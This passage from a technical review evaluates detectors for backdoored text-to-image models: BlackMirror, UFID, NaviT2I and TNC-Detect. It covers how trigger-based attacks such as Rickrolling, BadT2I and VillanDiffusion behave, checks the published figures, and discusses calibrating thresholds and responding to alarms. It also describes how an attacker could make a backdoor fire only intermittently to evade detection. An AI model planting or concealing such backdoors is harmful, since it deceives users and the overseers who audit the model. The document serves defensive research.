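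Generating more images makes the problem worse if the target has to appear in all of them. At $p=0.9$, it appears in ten out of ten images only 35% of the time. Requiring the target in at least four of five images, instead of all five, would raise the chance of detection from 33% to 74% at $p=0.8$. It would also flag more harmless additions, since an object that appears in half of all images would pass the test 19% of the time instead of 3%.

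An attacker could exploit this by training the backdoor to work only half of the time. It would still affect half of the triggered requests, but it would rarely appear in five images in a row. A tester who only counts appearances can't distinguish it from an ordinary object, such as a tree, that the model draws half of the time.

### Edits that try to break the trigger

MirrorVerify tries to keep the trigger while changing the rest of the prompt. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, instead make small changes to the wording that should damage any trigger but preserve the prompt's meaning. To try to prevent the attack, they have the model generate the image from the edited prompt instead of the original.

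The program edits the prompt in a fixed order. It first uses a dictionary to replace look-alike characters with ordinary English letters. It may then replace words with synonyms or translate them, turning "white cat" into "white gato". Finally, it inserts, deletes or swaps individual characters, turning "beautiful car" into "beautful car". In most of the tests, limits on how far a word's embedding may move help preserve the meaning.

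Chew and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with two triggers for each of three attacks. They used a CLIP model to classify whether each image showed the attacker's target, and measured FID on 3,000 clean captions of celebrity faces. Textual Inversion is the usual version of PaaS.

| Attack | Trigger | Attack success, original prompt | Attack success, edited prompt | FID, original | FID, edited |
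|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rickrolling | Either of two non-Latin characters | 100% | 0% | 41.36 | 31.25 |
| VillanDiffusion | "latte coffee" | 99% | 28% | 28.92 | 22.73 |
| VillanDiffusion | "mignneko" | 100% | 30% | 38.67 | 26.12 |
| Textual Inversion | "beautiful car" | 100% | 0% | 37.97 | 31.13 |
| Textual Inversion | "[V]" | 100% | 0% | 41.85 | 31.07 |

Editing the prompt stopped Rickrolling and Textual Inversion completely. In both attacks, the attacker moves the trigger's embedding towards the target but leaves similar words largely where they were. For example, in the poisoned model, the embedding of "beautiful car" is close to that of the attacker's target, a chow chow (a breed of dog), but the embedding of "beautiful automobile" is not. VillanDiffusion leaves the text encoder unchanged, and more than a quarter of its attacks still worked.

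These results probably overstate how well the method would work on an unknown backdoor, because Chew and colleagues chose different settings for different attacks. For Rickrolling they edited half of the words, but for "latte coffee" they edited every word and removed the limits on how far its meaning could change. A tester who doesn't know the attack would need a single group of settings that works across attacks. Chew and colleagues believe this is feasible but leave the search for one to future work.

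It is also unclear how much the edits harm clean images. FID improved in every test, but it doesn't measure whether each image follows its prompt. Zhang and colleagues agree that the edits work well against earlier attacks, but they call the method impractical because it strongly degrades clean images. Such harm matters less if the edited prompt is used only for testing, since the user can still receive the image from the original prompt. The edited prompt then only has to be clear enough to produce the requested objects.

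A tester could therefore run both kinds of variation. After finding a mismatch, they would generate one group of images from masked prompts and another from edited prompts. The likely explanations, which no published test has confirmed for this combination, are as follows:

| Masked prompts | Edited prompts | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch persists | Mismatch disappears | A trigger that depends on exact wording |
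| Mismatch persists | Mismatch persists | A habit of the model, or a trigger that survives the edits |
| Mismatch disappears | Mismatch persists | A habit or a trigger tied to a deleted object |
| Mismatch disappears | Mismatch disappears | Chance, an intermittent backdoor, or a fragile trigger such as a sentence structure |

The first result is the most informative. A misspelling should stop a backdoor that responds to a Cyrillic "o" from activating, but it should not stop the model from putting windows in kitchens. If a cat appears in all five masked images and in none of the five edited ones, this is unlikely to be chance. Even for an object that appears in half of all images regardless of the wording, the probability of this exact pattern is $0.5^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. The evidence is stronger if the requested dog returns in the edited images, because this shows that the edits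 did not make the prompt unintelligible.

However, the tester shouldn't require the mismatch to disappear from every image generated from an edited prompt. If VillanDiffusion's picture still appears 28% of the time after editing, all five images will lack it only about 19% of the time. A clear drop in frequency would be a better criterion, although measuring it requires more images.

Repeating the original prompt unchanged can help with the last row of the table. A mismatch that appears every time with the exact wording but disappears after any change points to a fragile trigger. It is still difficult to distinguish a chance mismatch from a backdoor that activates only intermittently. Generating five images for each of the three tests would require 15 extra images per request.

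The combination is least useful against triggers that read like normal text. Li, Li and colleagues note that defences that change the text often work less well when triggers are more natural and more closely tied to the prompt's ordinary meaning. If a logo appears whenever a prompt is about dogs, however the user words it, both tests will give the same result as for the kitchen window. A person may still recognise that an unrequested logo is more suspicious than a window, but only by judging what the image shows, not by repeating the tests.

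## How well the detectors do in published tests

The fullest comparison of black-box detectors comes from *BlackMirror*, which Li and colleagues presented at CVPR in 2026. They tested their own detector alongside UFID and the CLIP baseline in eight settings, each pairing an attack with a target. Following the BackdoorDM benchmark, they used Stable Diffusion v1.5, and they took their versions of the PaaS, Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion attacks from that benchmark. A language model wrote the prompts in the style of Flickr photo captions, and half the prompts contained a trigger.

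| Attack and target | F1, *BlackMirror* | F1, UFID | F1, CLIP | False positives, *BlackMirror* | False positives, UFID | False positives, CLIP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BadT2I, dog to cat | 87.0 | 66.7 | 56.0 | 14.3% | 52.0% | 44.0% |
| EvilEdit, cat to zebra | 85.7 | 60.9 | 73.7 | 10.3% | 37.9% | 50.0% |
| PaaS, dog to cat | 97.8 | 63.0 | 82.8 | 0% | 51.9% | 28.0% |
| Rickrolling, dog to cat | 98.0 | 94.6 | 82.8 | 4.0% | 60.0% | 36.0% |
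| VillanDiffusion, fixed picture | 80.0 | 90.9 | 75.8 | 28.1% | 0% | 64.0% |
| BadT2I, patch | 90.6 | 68.9 | 50.0 | 16.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| Rickrolling, black-and-white | 90.9 | 62.5 | 65.3 | 20.0% | 68.4% | 32.0% |
| BadT2I, black-and-white | 85.7 | 71.0 | 38.1 | 28.0% | 60.0% | 36.0% |
| Average | 89.5 | 72.3 | 65.6 | 15.1% | 48.8% | 42.5% |

*BlackMirror* had the highest F1 in seven settings. UFID had the highest on VillanDiffusion's fixed picture, by almost 11 points, though Li and colleagues call it only "slightly higher". UFID caught 83% of the working backdoors there and flagged no clean requests, while *BlackMirror* caught all of them but also flagged 28% of the clean requests.

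In six of the other settings, UFID's F1 lies between 60.9 and 71.0, close to the 66.7 a detector would get by flagging every request in an evenly split test. Recall minus the false positive rate is a clearer measure, because it is zero for any detector that flags clean and backdoored requests equally often. On average, *BlackMirror* scores 80 points on this measure, UFID 31 and CLIP 29. On Rickrolling's black-and-white style, UFID scores −4 because it flagged clean requests slightly more often than backdoored ones.

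### A second set of targets

Li and colleagues repeated the test with the same attacks but different targets, and published the results in the *BlackMirror* supplement. This table gives recall and the false positive rate (FPR):

| Attack and target | Recall, *BlackMirror* | FPR, *BlackMirror* | Recall, UFID | FPR, UFID | Recall, CLIP | FPR, CLIP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BadT2I, motorbike to bike | 52.0% | 20.0% | 72.0% | 68.0% | 16.0% | 4.0% |
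| EvilEdit, dog to cat | 90.5% | 10.3% | 82.9% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 24.0% |
| PaaS, backpack to clock | 90.0% | 13.3% | 80.0% | 68.0% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Rickrolling, dog to bird | 100% | 4.0% | 100% | 53.8% | 72.0% | 8.0% |
| VillanDiffusion, second picture | 96.0% | 8.0% | 96.0% | 66.0% | 100% | 24.0% |
| BadT2I, second patch | 100% | 24.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% | 48.0% | 44.0% |
| Rickrolling, pixel art | 100% | 4.0% | 24.0% | 60.0% | 68.0% | 4.0% |
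| BadT2I, oil painting | 92.0% | 4.0% | 25.0% | 41.2% | 40.0% | 48.0% |
| Average | 90.1% | 11.0% | 66.5% | 58.6% | 65.5% | 21.0% |

*BlackMirror*'s average F1 hardly changed, at 88.5, but its recall on motorbike-to-bike fell to 52%. Its F1 there was 60.5, almost the same as UFID's 60.0, but *BlackMirror*'s alarms were more informative. UFID flagged 72% of the backdoored requests and 68% of the clean ones, so its alarms barely distinguished the two.

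UFID's advantage on fixed pictures disappeared too. It flagged no clean requests in the first VillanDiffusion test and 66% of them in the second, which suggests that its threshold suited only one of the two models. The simple CLIP baseline overtook UFID on average F1, 67.5 to 58.7, and beat *BlackMirror* when PaaS turned a backpack into a clock. CLIP caught every swap in that test and wrongly flagged 12% of clean requests. A single score for the whole image was enough there because a clock has little in common with a backpack.

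### Recovering the counts behind the percentages

The main paper describes 200 prompts per setting. The percentages for *BlackMirror* in the main test, however, all fit 50 scored cases, as they do in the supplement's test of how many images to generate:

| Attack and target | Backdoored cases caught | Clean cases flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| BadT2I, dog to cat | 20 of 22 | 4 of 28 |
| EvilEdit, cat to zebra | 18 of 21 | 3 of 29 |
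| PaaS, dog to cat | 22 of 23 | 0 of 27 |
| Rickrolling, dog to cat | 25 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| VillanDiffusion, fixed picture | 18 of 18 | 9 of 32 |
| BadT2I, patch | 24 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| Rickrolling, black-and-white | 25 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| BadT2I, black-and-white | 24 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Total | 176 of 184 | 33 of 216 |

Small counts leave a lot of room for chance. Wilson's formula gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ cases:

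$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $z=1.96$, this is a 95% interval. For BadT2I's 4 false alarms in 28 clean cases, it runs from about 6% to 31%. If the counts were four times as large, so that they added up to 200, it would run from 9% to 22%. Even PaaS's result of no false alarms in 27 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. Differences of a few percentage points between settings therefore mean little. Pooling all 216 clean cases narrows the range to 11% to 21%, but that range applies only to this mixture of prompts and models.

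The same percentages also show how many clean cases there were for each backdoored one. With precision $P$, recall $R$ and the false positive rate $F$,

$$\frac{\text{clean cases}}{\text{backdoored cases}}=\frac{R\,(1-P)}{P\,F}.$$

On Rickrolling's dog-to-cat attack, the ratio of clean to backdoored cases is 1 for *BlackMirror*, with 25 of each. For UFID, the precision of 79.55%, recall of 100% and false positive rate of 60% imply a ratio of 0.43, or 15 clean cases and 35 backdoored ones. UFID's F1 of 94.6 looks close to *BlackMirror*'s 98.0 partly because of this mixture, since flagging all 50 cases would already have given an F1 of 82.4.

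Some of the figures contradict each other. The text gives false positive rates below 5% for BadT2I and EvilEdit, the two object-replacement attacks it names, but the table gives 14.29% and 10.34%. Only PaaS and Rickrolling's object replacement stay below 5%. In the test without the stability check, the figures are 28% for Rickrolling's black-and-white style and 20% for BadT2I's, the reverse of the main results. The main results are probably right, because they agree with the precision figures. UFID's precision on EvilEdit is listed as 64.00%, but it would have to be 56.00% to match the recall and F1. None of these errors changes the ranking, but the claim about false positives would mislead anyone who read only the text.

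### How a case comes to count as backdoored

These tests count triggered prompts as clean if their images lack the attacker's target. A vision-language model checks the images for the target. For object replacement, the evaluators ask it, "Does the image contain {object}?", where {object} is the target's name.

If 25 of every 50 prompts carried a trigger, the counts suggest that three triggered prompts were counted as clean in the dog-to-cat test of BadT2I, and seven in the first VillanDiffusion test. If *BlackMirror* flagged any of those seven, each counted as a false alarm, although a service would presumably want to know about the trigger. This could explain up to seven of the nine false alarms in that test.

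The labelling question is worded almost identically to the one MirrorVerify uses for its own judge. If the same VLM does both jobs, it can make the same mistake twice. For example, if the poisoned model draws an odd-looking cat and the VLM misidentifies it as a dog both times, the case is labelled clean and the detector is scored as correct for passing it. A person would have recorded a missed backdoor. Such errors favour *BlackMirror* over UFID, which doesn't use a VLM.

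Besides the lenient synonym check, labelling errors may help explain *BlackMirror*'s 52% recall in the motorbike test. The target's name is "bike", and a VLM could reasonably label a motorbike as a bike. A triggered request that still produced a motorbike would then count as a working backdoor, and *BlackMirror* would lose recall for correctly not flagging it. The percentages fit 25 backdoored cases, so every triggered prompt apparently counted as a success. With only 50 images per setting, a person could label them all in an afternoon to find out how much of the problem lies in the labels.

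### Detectors that see inside the model

Li and colleagues also list results for three white-box detectors. T2IShield searches the cross-attention maps for a trigger word whose pattern takes over the patterns of the other words, according to Li, Li and colleagues, a different group. GrainPS looks for words whose attention projections don't fit their meaning. NaviT2I hides one token of the prompt at a time and measures how much the model's neuron activity changes at the start of denoising.

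| Detector | Access | Recall | False positive rate | Difference | F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GrainPS (four settings only) | White-box | 91.0% | 8.1% | 82.9 | 91.3 |
| *BlackMirror* | Black-box | 95.4% | 15.1% | 80.3 | 89.5 |
| NaviT2I | White-box | 84.8% | 9.3% | 75.5 | 87.1 |
| UFID | Black-box | 79.6% | 48.8% | 30.8 | 72.3 |
| CLIP | Black-box | 71.9% | 42.5% | 29.4 | 65.6 |
| T2IShield | White-box | 43.2% | 45.3% | −2.1 | 47.3 |

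In this test, *BlackMirror* performed only slightly worse for lacking access to the weights. NaviT2I raised fewer false alarms than *BlackMirror* but missed more backdoors, especially EvilEdit's, of which it caught 62% compared with *BlackMirror*'s 86%. GrainPS has no results for patches, styles or BadT2I's object replacement. On the four settings it covers, *BlackMirror*'s average F1 is 90.4, about one point lower than GrainPS's.

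These comparisons are less exact than they look in a single table. NaviT2I's percentages are consistent with about 100 cases per setting, not 50. GrainPS's false positive rate of 0.89% on Rickrolling is possible only with at least 112 clean cases, so its figures must come from a larger test. T2IShield's result is also suspiciously poor, because it did no better than guessing here but has done well in some other tests.

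### The same detectors in other tests

Three more papers from 2026 tested UFID and NaviT2I as baselines for new detectors, and those new detectors all need access to more than the images. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, February 2026) used Stable Diffusion v1.4 and prompts from MS-COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. In April, Li, Li and colleagues used the same model and 1,000 prompts from the same collection, half of them with triggers. In September, *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* used Stable Diffusion v1.5, with 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts for each attack. None of the three papers tested *BlackMirror*, so they can't be used to check its figures.

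The table shows the AUC (0.5 is equivalent to guessing) for the four attacks that appear in at least two of the papers. The last row shows the average over all five attacks in each paper.

| Attack | UFID, February | UFID, April | UFID, September | NaviT2I, February | NaviT2I, April | NaviT2I, September |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BadT2I | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| EvilEdit | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
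| VillanDiffusion | 0.98 | 1.00 | not tested | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Rickrolling | not tested | 0.37 | 0.62 | not tested | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Average of five attacks | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

UFID again detected backdoors that produce a fixed picture almost perfectly and did poorly on the rest. Its AUC of 0.29 for BadT2I in the April test means that triggered requests usually produced images that were less alike than those from clean requests, whereas UFID flags requests whose images are more alike. Rickrolling showed the same reversal in that test.

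NaviT2I leads UFID by 20 to 39 points on average. Most of this gap seems to come from UFID's reliance on similarity between images, rather than from its lack of access to the model's internals. The two are practically level on VillanDiffusion, where similarity is the right signal. In its own test, *BlackMirror* came close to NaviT2I, although it also works from images alone.

Published results also differ for the same detector against the same attack. On SDXL, NaviT2I's accuracy against EvilEdit was 49.7% according to Wang, Gu and colleagues and 96.2% in the September paper. T2IShield's covariance version had an AUC of 0.51 for BadT2I in the February paper and 0.998 in the April paper. Each group built or downloaded its own backdoored models and chose its own prompts, and these choices evidently affect the results as much as the detector does. In each of the three papers, the new detector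 also had the best average. Some results, such as *BlackMirror*'s F1 of 89.5, have been measured only by the detector's inventors. Another group's score for *BlackMirror* could easily differ by more than its lead over NaviT2I.

For EvilEdit, Li, Li and colleagues took their clean prompts at random from MS-COCO, but all of their triggered prompts mentioned a cat, so a detector could in principle score well by telling cat prompts from other prompts. The September column may not be strictly comparable with the others, because its AUCs may have been calculated from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores, in which case they would still depend on the threshold. In that paper, the accuracy and AUC of every detector on Stable Diffusion v1.5 differ by at most 1.1 points, as one would expect from such a calculation. If the scores of clean and triggered prompts followed bell curves of equal width, UFID's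 accuracy of 71.5% on BadT2I would normally go with an AUC of about 0.79 instead of the reported 0.71.

### A detector that reads the noise log

Wang, Gu and colleagues consider an auditor who can't see the model's weights but gets a log from the service provider. The log contains the noise that the model predicted at each denoising step. Their detector, TNC-Detect, measures how much that prediction changes from one step to the next:

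$$\text{TNC}_t=\text{MSE}\big(\hat\epsilon_t,\hat\epsilon_{t-1}\big)$$

MSE is the mean squared error, and $\hat\epsilon_t$ is the predicted noise at step $t$. The predictions change smoothly with a clean prompt, but a trigger pulls the picture towards the attacker's target, and the prediction jumps at some steps.

The provider also supplies logs for 500 clean prompts. From these the auditor calculates the usual value $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ for each step, and flags a request if any of the steps checked exceeds

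$$\tau_t=\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t.$$

The factor $k_t$ ranges from 2.5 to 6. It is highest at the steps where clean predictions vary least, because a small fluctuation there would otherwise cause a false alarm.

Across the five attacks, TNC-Detect averaged 86.1% accuracy, compared with 75.1% for NaviT2I and 64.5% for UFID. It was least accurate against EvilEdit and the DreamBooth version of PaaS, at about 75% for each. TNC-Detect needs about eight denoising steps per request on average, while UFID needs 200 to make four images.

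Ordinary customers can't use this method, because they receive only the picture and not the log. An auditor needs the provider to supply the logs and has to trust that they are genuine. The clean logs must also match the user's settings. When Wang, Gu and colleagues recorded clean logs at a guidance scale of 7.5 and then checked images made at other scales, detection got much worse. Recording a separate set of clean logs for each scale solved the problem.

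### Results on newer image models

The September paper also covers three models besides Stable Diffusion v1.5. SDXL still uses a U-Net, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 and PixArt-α replace it with a diffusion transformer, a network that processes the picture as a sequence of small pieces. The paper's own detector, NDDL, has white-box access and learns how a model's internal signals normally change from step to step.

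| Model | Accuracy, UFID | Accuracy, NaviT2I | Accuracy, NDDL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5, five attacks | 63.4% | 90.0% | 98.1% |
| SDXL, five attacks | 60.9% | 87.0% | 98.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, Rickrolling | 42.2% | 83.8% | 91.2% |
| PixArt-α | 52.5% | 85.5% | 92.3% |

For Rickrolling alone, UFID's accuracy was 62.0% on Stable Diffusion v1.5, 55.8% on SDXL and 42.2% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the last of which is worse than chance. The decline is surprising because UFID examines only the finished images, regardless of what kind of network made them. Rassin and colleagues found that stronger models produce less varied images, which may explain the decline. Clean images from similar prompts would resemble each other more, leaving less of a difference for UFID to detect.

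Detectors that read internal signals must be adapted to each new model design. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, another transformer model, predicts a velocity, the direction in which the picture should change, instead of the noise, so Wang, Gu and colleagues had to compare the latent pictures at successive steps and choose new thresholds. After these changes, TNC-Detect averaged 81.1% accuracy against two versions of BadT2I, and NaviT2I averaged 51.2%. NaviT2I did much better on Stable Diffusion 3.5, but that test used a different attack.

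The published results for *BlackMirror* cover only Stable Diffusion v1.5. It needs only prompts and images, so it should run on newer models unchanged. Newer models leave out fewer requested objects, which should prevent some false alarms. But if their images also vary less, a harmless addition is more likely to appear in all five of the new images it generates, which could cause other false alarms.

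## Setting the threshold and acting on an alarm

A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more backdoors. Li and colleagues tried five thresholds for MirrorVerify's object check and published the results for four object-replacement attacks in the supplement to *BlackMirror*. Each cell in this table gives recall, then the false positive rate:

| Threshold | BadT2I | EvilEdit | PaaS | Rickrolling |
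|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 100% / 50.0% | 100% / 41.4% | 100% / 44.4% | 100% / 28.0% |
| 0.9 | 100% / 35.7% | 100% / 31.0% | 95.7% / 22.2% | 100% / 8.0% |
| 0.99 | 84.0% / 28.0% | 95.2% / 17.2% | 95.7% / 18.5% | 100% / 4.0% |
| 0.999 | 90.9% / 14.3% | 85.7% / 10.3% | 95.7% / 0% | 100% / 4.0% |
| 0.9999 | 50.0% / 14.3% | 81.0% / 10.3% | 91.3% / 0% | 100% / 4.0% |

On BadT2I, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.999 cuts the false positive rate from 50% to 14% and loses only two of the 22 working backdoors. Raising it further to 0.9999 loses nine more and removes no false alarms.

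The other attacks show a similar pattern. If the percentages come from about 50 cases per attack, as they seem to, the four tests together contain 91 working backdoors and 109 clean cases. At a threshold of 0.9, the detector catches 90 of the backdoors and flags 27 clean cases. At 0.999, it catches 85 and flags 8. At 0.9999, it catches only 74 and still flags 8.

Recall on BadT2I rises from 84.0% to 90.9% when the threshold goes from 0.99 to 0.999. This can't happen if both results come from the same scores, because a stricter threshold can never flag more requests. The figures at 0.99 fit 25 backdoored and 25 clean cases, while the rest of the column fits 22 and 28, so the 0.99 figures probably come from a separate run.

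Some of the eight false alarms that remain at 0.9999 may come from harmless objects that are so obvious in every new image that no practical threshold would prevent an alarm. Others may come from the patch and style checks, which don't use this threshold. According to the supplement, the same trade-off holds for patch and style attacks, but the published results cover only object replacement.

### Why 0.999 may not suit another system

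Li and colleagues chose 0.999 because it gave the best balance in these tests. The results at that setting are identical to those in the main comparison, so the team evidently tuned the threshold on the same cases they used to report the detector's performance. The object check in *BlackMirror* does have a hand-tuned threshold, although Li and colleagues write in the main paper that the method "avoids hand-tuned thresholds".

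The second set of targets gives a fairer test, assuming that Li and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.999. Across the same four attacks, the average false positive rate rose from 7.2% in the first set to 11.9% in the second. Average recall fell from 93% to 83%, mainly because of the motorbike test. With so few cases, chance could explain the extra false alarms. Both sets used the same VLM and image model, so they don't show how well the threshold works with others.

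A different VLM could change the scores considerably. *CLOSE* asked two VLMs whether particular objects were in an image and rejected objects whose probability of "yes" fell below a threshold. Rejecting 35% of the objects required a threshold of 0.75 with LLaVA-1.5-7B but 0.9999 with Qwen3-VL-8B. Replacing the judge in MirrorVerify while keeping the threshold at 0.999 could therefore make the detector much stricter or much more lenient.

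Even a compressed copy of the same VLM may need a new threshold. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) tested a 4-bit version of *BlackMirror*'s judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 2,000 general questions about pictures. Its confidence stayed at about 0.999, although only 55.6% of its answers were correct. Erol calculated confidence from the probabilities of all the words in an answer, so the figure isn't directly comparable with MirrorVerify's. But MirrorVerify's scores also lie close together near the threshold. In the BadT2I test, nine of the 22 working backdoors scored between 0.999 and 0.9999, so a slight shift in the scores could change many verdicts.

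Rounding can cause a similar problem. *CLOSE* found that many of Qwen3-VL-8B's probabilities became exactly 1 in single precision, the usual 32-bit number format, and switched to double precision. The problem is worse in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which people often run such models. It has no values between about 0.996 and 1, so 0.999 itself rounds to 1. A tester can avoid this by calculating the shortfall from 1 directly, in higher precision:

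$$1-s=\frac{1}{1+\exp(l_{\text{yes}}-l_{\text{no}})}$$

A new image model may add other harmless objects, or add them more regularly, which would raise the scores of clean requests even if the VLM stayed the same.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes this kind of failure in a white-box detector for language models. The detector's threshold was the highest score among a set of clean models. Two further clean models, trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, scored 5% and 6% above that threshold, causing false alarms. Adjusting the scores for the size of each model's weight changes removed both false alarms. The original false positive rate had looked better because all the clean models used to measure it shared one training recipe.

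### Recalibrating on clean prompts

A tester can recalibrate the threshold without a triggered prompt. The tester collects prompts like those real users send, removes any unusual characters, and runs the full detector on each prompt. The tester then sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of these clean prompts, such as 5%, score above it.

*Probe before You Talk* (2025) tested this approach with BEAT, a black-box backdoor detector for language models. It set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from 100 clean samples. On other clean samples, the false positive rate was 5% to 8%, close to the intended 5%, and BEAT caught 99% to 100% of triggered samples.

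The number of clean prompts limits how low a false positive rate the tester can aim for. If the threshold is the $k$-th highest of $n$ clean scores, a new clean request exceeds it with probability

$$\frac{k}{n+1},$$

provided that it resembles the calibration prompts and no scores are tied. With 100 prompts, using the fifth-highest score gives about 5%. This is an average over many possible calibration sets, and a particular set of 100 could easily give 3% or 7%. For a rate of 0.1%, the tester needs at least 999 prompts and has to use the highest score. At *BlackMirror*'s speed, that takes about seven hours.

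UFID sets its threshold at the highest score among the clean samples. That maximum tends to rise as the sample grows, so the detector misses more backdoors. This may explain why Guan and colleagues found that more clean samples made UFID's performance more stable, but a very large number made it slightly worse. They suggest that the extra samples add noise, but the rising threshold is a simpler explanation. A threshold set at a high percentile of the clean scores is less sensitive to one unusual prompt, including one that happens to contain the trigger.

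TNC-Detect sets its threshold at the average clean score plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The same rule appears in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, but it is a poor fit for MirrorVerify, whose scores can't exceed 1. If clean requests averaged 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3, a threshold two standard deviations above the average would be 1.2, so MirrorVerify would never raise an alarm.

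*CLOSE* also sets its threshold by rank, so differences in scale between VLMs don't affect it. It starts from 100 to 200 unlabelled images and updates the threshold after every ten new ones. In 18 test runs, the share of objects it rejected stayed within 3.3 percentage points of the target. Updating the threshold this way would be risky for a backdoor detector, because a wave of triggered requests would raise the threshold and help later ones pass.

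The patch and style checks need their own calibration. A tester who wants a total false positive rate of at most 3% could allow 1% for each of the three checks, since the total can't exceed their sum. The object check may not be able to meet that 1% limit. If 5% of clean requests contain a harmless addition with a score that rounds to 1, no threshold below 1 can bring that check's rate under 5%. Improving the list of suspicious objects would then help more than changing the threshold.

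### More suspicious items, more false alarms

*BlackMirror* checks an average of 3.14 suspicious items per request, and one stable item is enough for an alarm. Its average false positive rate of 15.1% therefore implies a lower rate for each harmless item. If every clean request had 3.14 items and each passed the stability check independently with probability $p$, then

$$1-(1-p)^{3.14}=0.151,\qquad p=1-0.849^{1/3.14}\approx0.051.$$

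Each harmless item would pass about 5% of the time. With six items, the chance of a false alarm would be 27%, and with ten it would be 41%. A crowded street scene is therefore more likely to cause a false alarm than a portrait against a blank wall, even if the VLM is equally accurate on each object.

Real items are not independent. A kitchen that always has a stove may also always have a sink, so both items would pass or fail together. If all the items on a request's list passed or failed together, each would pass 15.1% of the time. The true rate is probably between 5% and 15%, although the published average of 3.14 may include triggered requests as well as clean ones.

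The final score is the highest on the list, so calibrating on it accounts for the average number of items. But crowded images will still cause disproportionately many false alarms. A tester could set separate thresholds for short and long lists, or divide the allowed false alarm rate by the number of items. With a limit of 5% and five items, each item could cause a false alarm at most 1% of the time. Dividing the rate guarantees the overall limit even if the items are related, but it makes backdoors harder to detect in crowded images.

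### When triggered requests are rare

Triggered requests are probably far rarer on a real service than in the published tests, where they make up half. If a share $\pi$ of requests activates a backdoor, and the detector has recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}.$$

The following table applies *BlackMirror*'s average recall of 95.4% and false positive rate of 15.1% to 100,000 requests:

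| Share with an active backdoor | Backdoors caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One in two | 47,700 | 7,550 | 86% |
| One in ten | 9,540 | 13,590 | 41% |
| One in a hundred | 954 | 14,949 | 6% |
| One in a thousand | 95 | 15,085 | 0.6% |

The detector works equally well in every row. At a prevalence of one in a thousand, it still catches 95 of the 100 active backdoors, but about 158 of every 159 alarms are false. Even perfect recall would leave precision below 0.7%.

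For half of the alarms to be right, the number of backdoors caught has to equal the number of false alarms:

$$F=\frac{\pi R}{1-\pi}=\frac{0.001\times0.954}{0.999}\approx0.00095$$

The false positive rate would have to be about 0.1%, or roughly one-160th of the current average. The published tests are far too small to show a rate that low. A tester would need about 3,000 clean requests without one false alarm to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%.

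An alarm multiplies the odds of an active backdoor by $95.4/15.1\approx6.3$. This raises even odds to about 6 to 1, but odds of 1 to 999 only to about 1 to 158. The starting odds differ between services; for example, a site for cat lovers might receive the trigger "beautiful cat" many times a day.

### What screening costs

*BlackMirror* takes an average of 25.5 seconds per request, compared with 24.0 for UFID. At *BlackMirror*'s speed, a machine with two RTX 3090 graphics cards could check about 3,400 requests a day, one at a time. A service with a million requests a day would need about 295 of these machines.

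MirrorMatch can't reduce this load much by clearing requests early. It finds a mismatch in 93% of clean requests, so only about 7% could skip MirrorVerify and its five extra images. Stopping as soon as every suspicious object has failed the stability check would save more.

A filter that takes less compute could run first, but it would have to miss very few backdoors, because the requests it clears would skip the later stages. The CLIP baseline needs no extra images and clears 57.5% of clean requests on average, which would more than halve the load on those stages. But it also misses 28% of working backdoors.

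The service also has to decide whether to hold each image until the check is complete. Doing so prevents flagged images from reaching the user but adds most of the 25 seconds to every request. Sending the image immediately and checking it afterwards avoids the delay and may be enough if the aim is to collect evidence about the model. It would be a poor choice where one harmful image matters. Guan and colleagues, for example, warn of backdoors that show children inappropriate images.

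### Refusing, regenerating, rerunning or asking a person

The simplest response to an alarm is to refuse the request, as Guan and colleagues designed UFID to do. Refusing keeps the attacker's target from reaching the user whenever the detector recognises it. But at a false positive rate of 15.1%, the service would also refuse about one clean request in seven. That might be acceptable in a drawing app for young children, but most customers of a general image service would probably leave.

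The other responses are supported by reasoning rather than published tests. One is to return a different image, preferably generated from a version of the prompt edited with synonyms or small misspellings, like those Chew and colleagues used to disable triggers. Sending the same prompt again would leave the trigger in place, and MirrorVerify's masked prompts also keep the trigger and omit objects the user wanted. If the alarm was false, the user loses little, because the edited prompt should still produce roughly the right picture. Editing prompts only after an alarm would also avoid reducing image quality for most clean requests. The service should check the new image too, since more than a quarter of VillanDiffusion's attacks survived the edits.

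A service could also repeat the check with new images before doing anything the user would notice. If it did this only after an alarm, the extra work would average about four seconds per clean request. If the errors in repeated checks were independent, four alarms in a row would raise odds of 1 to 999 to about 1.6 to 1. But repetition mainly removes chance errors, and many of *BlackMirror*'s false alarms persisted when it generated more images. A backdoor that works only intermittently might also fail to reappear, and the service would then dismiss a correct alarm.

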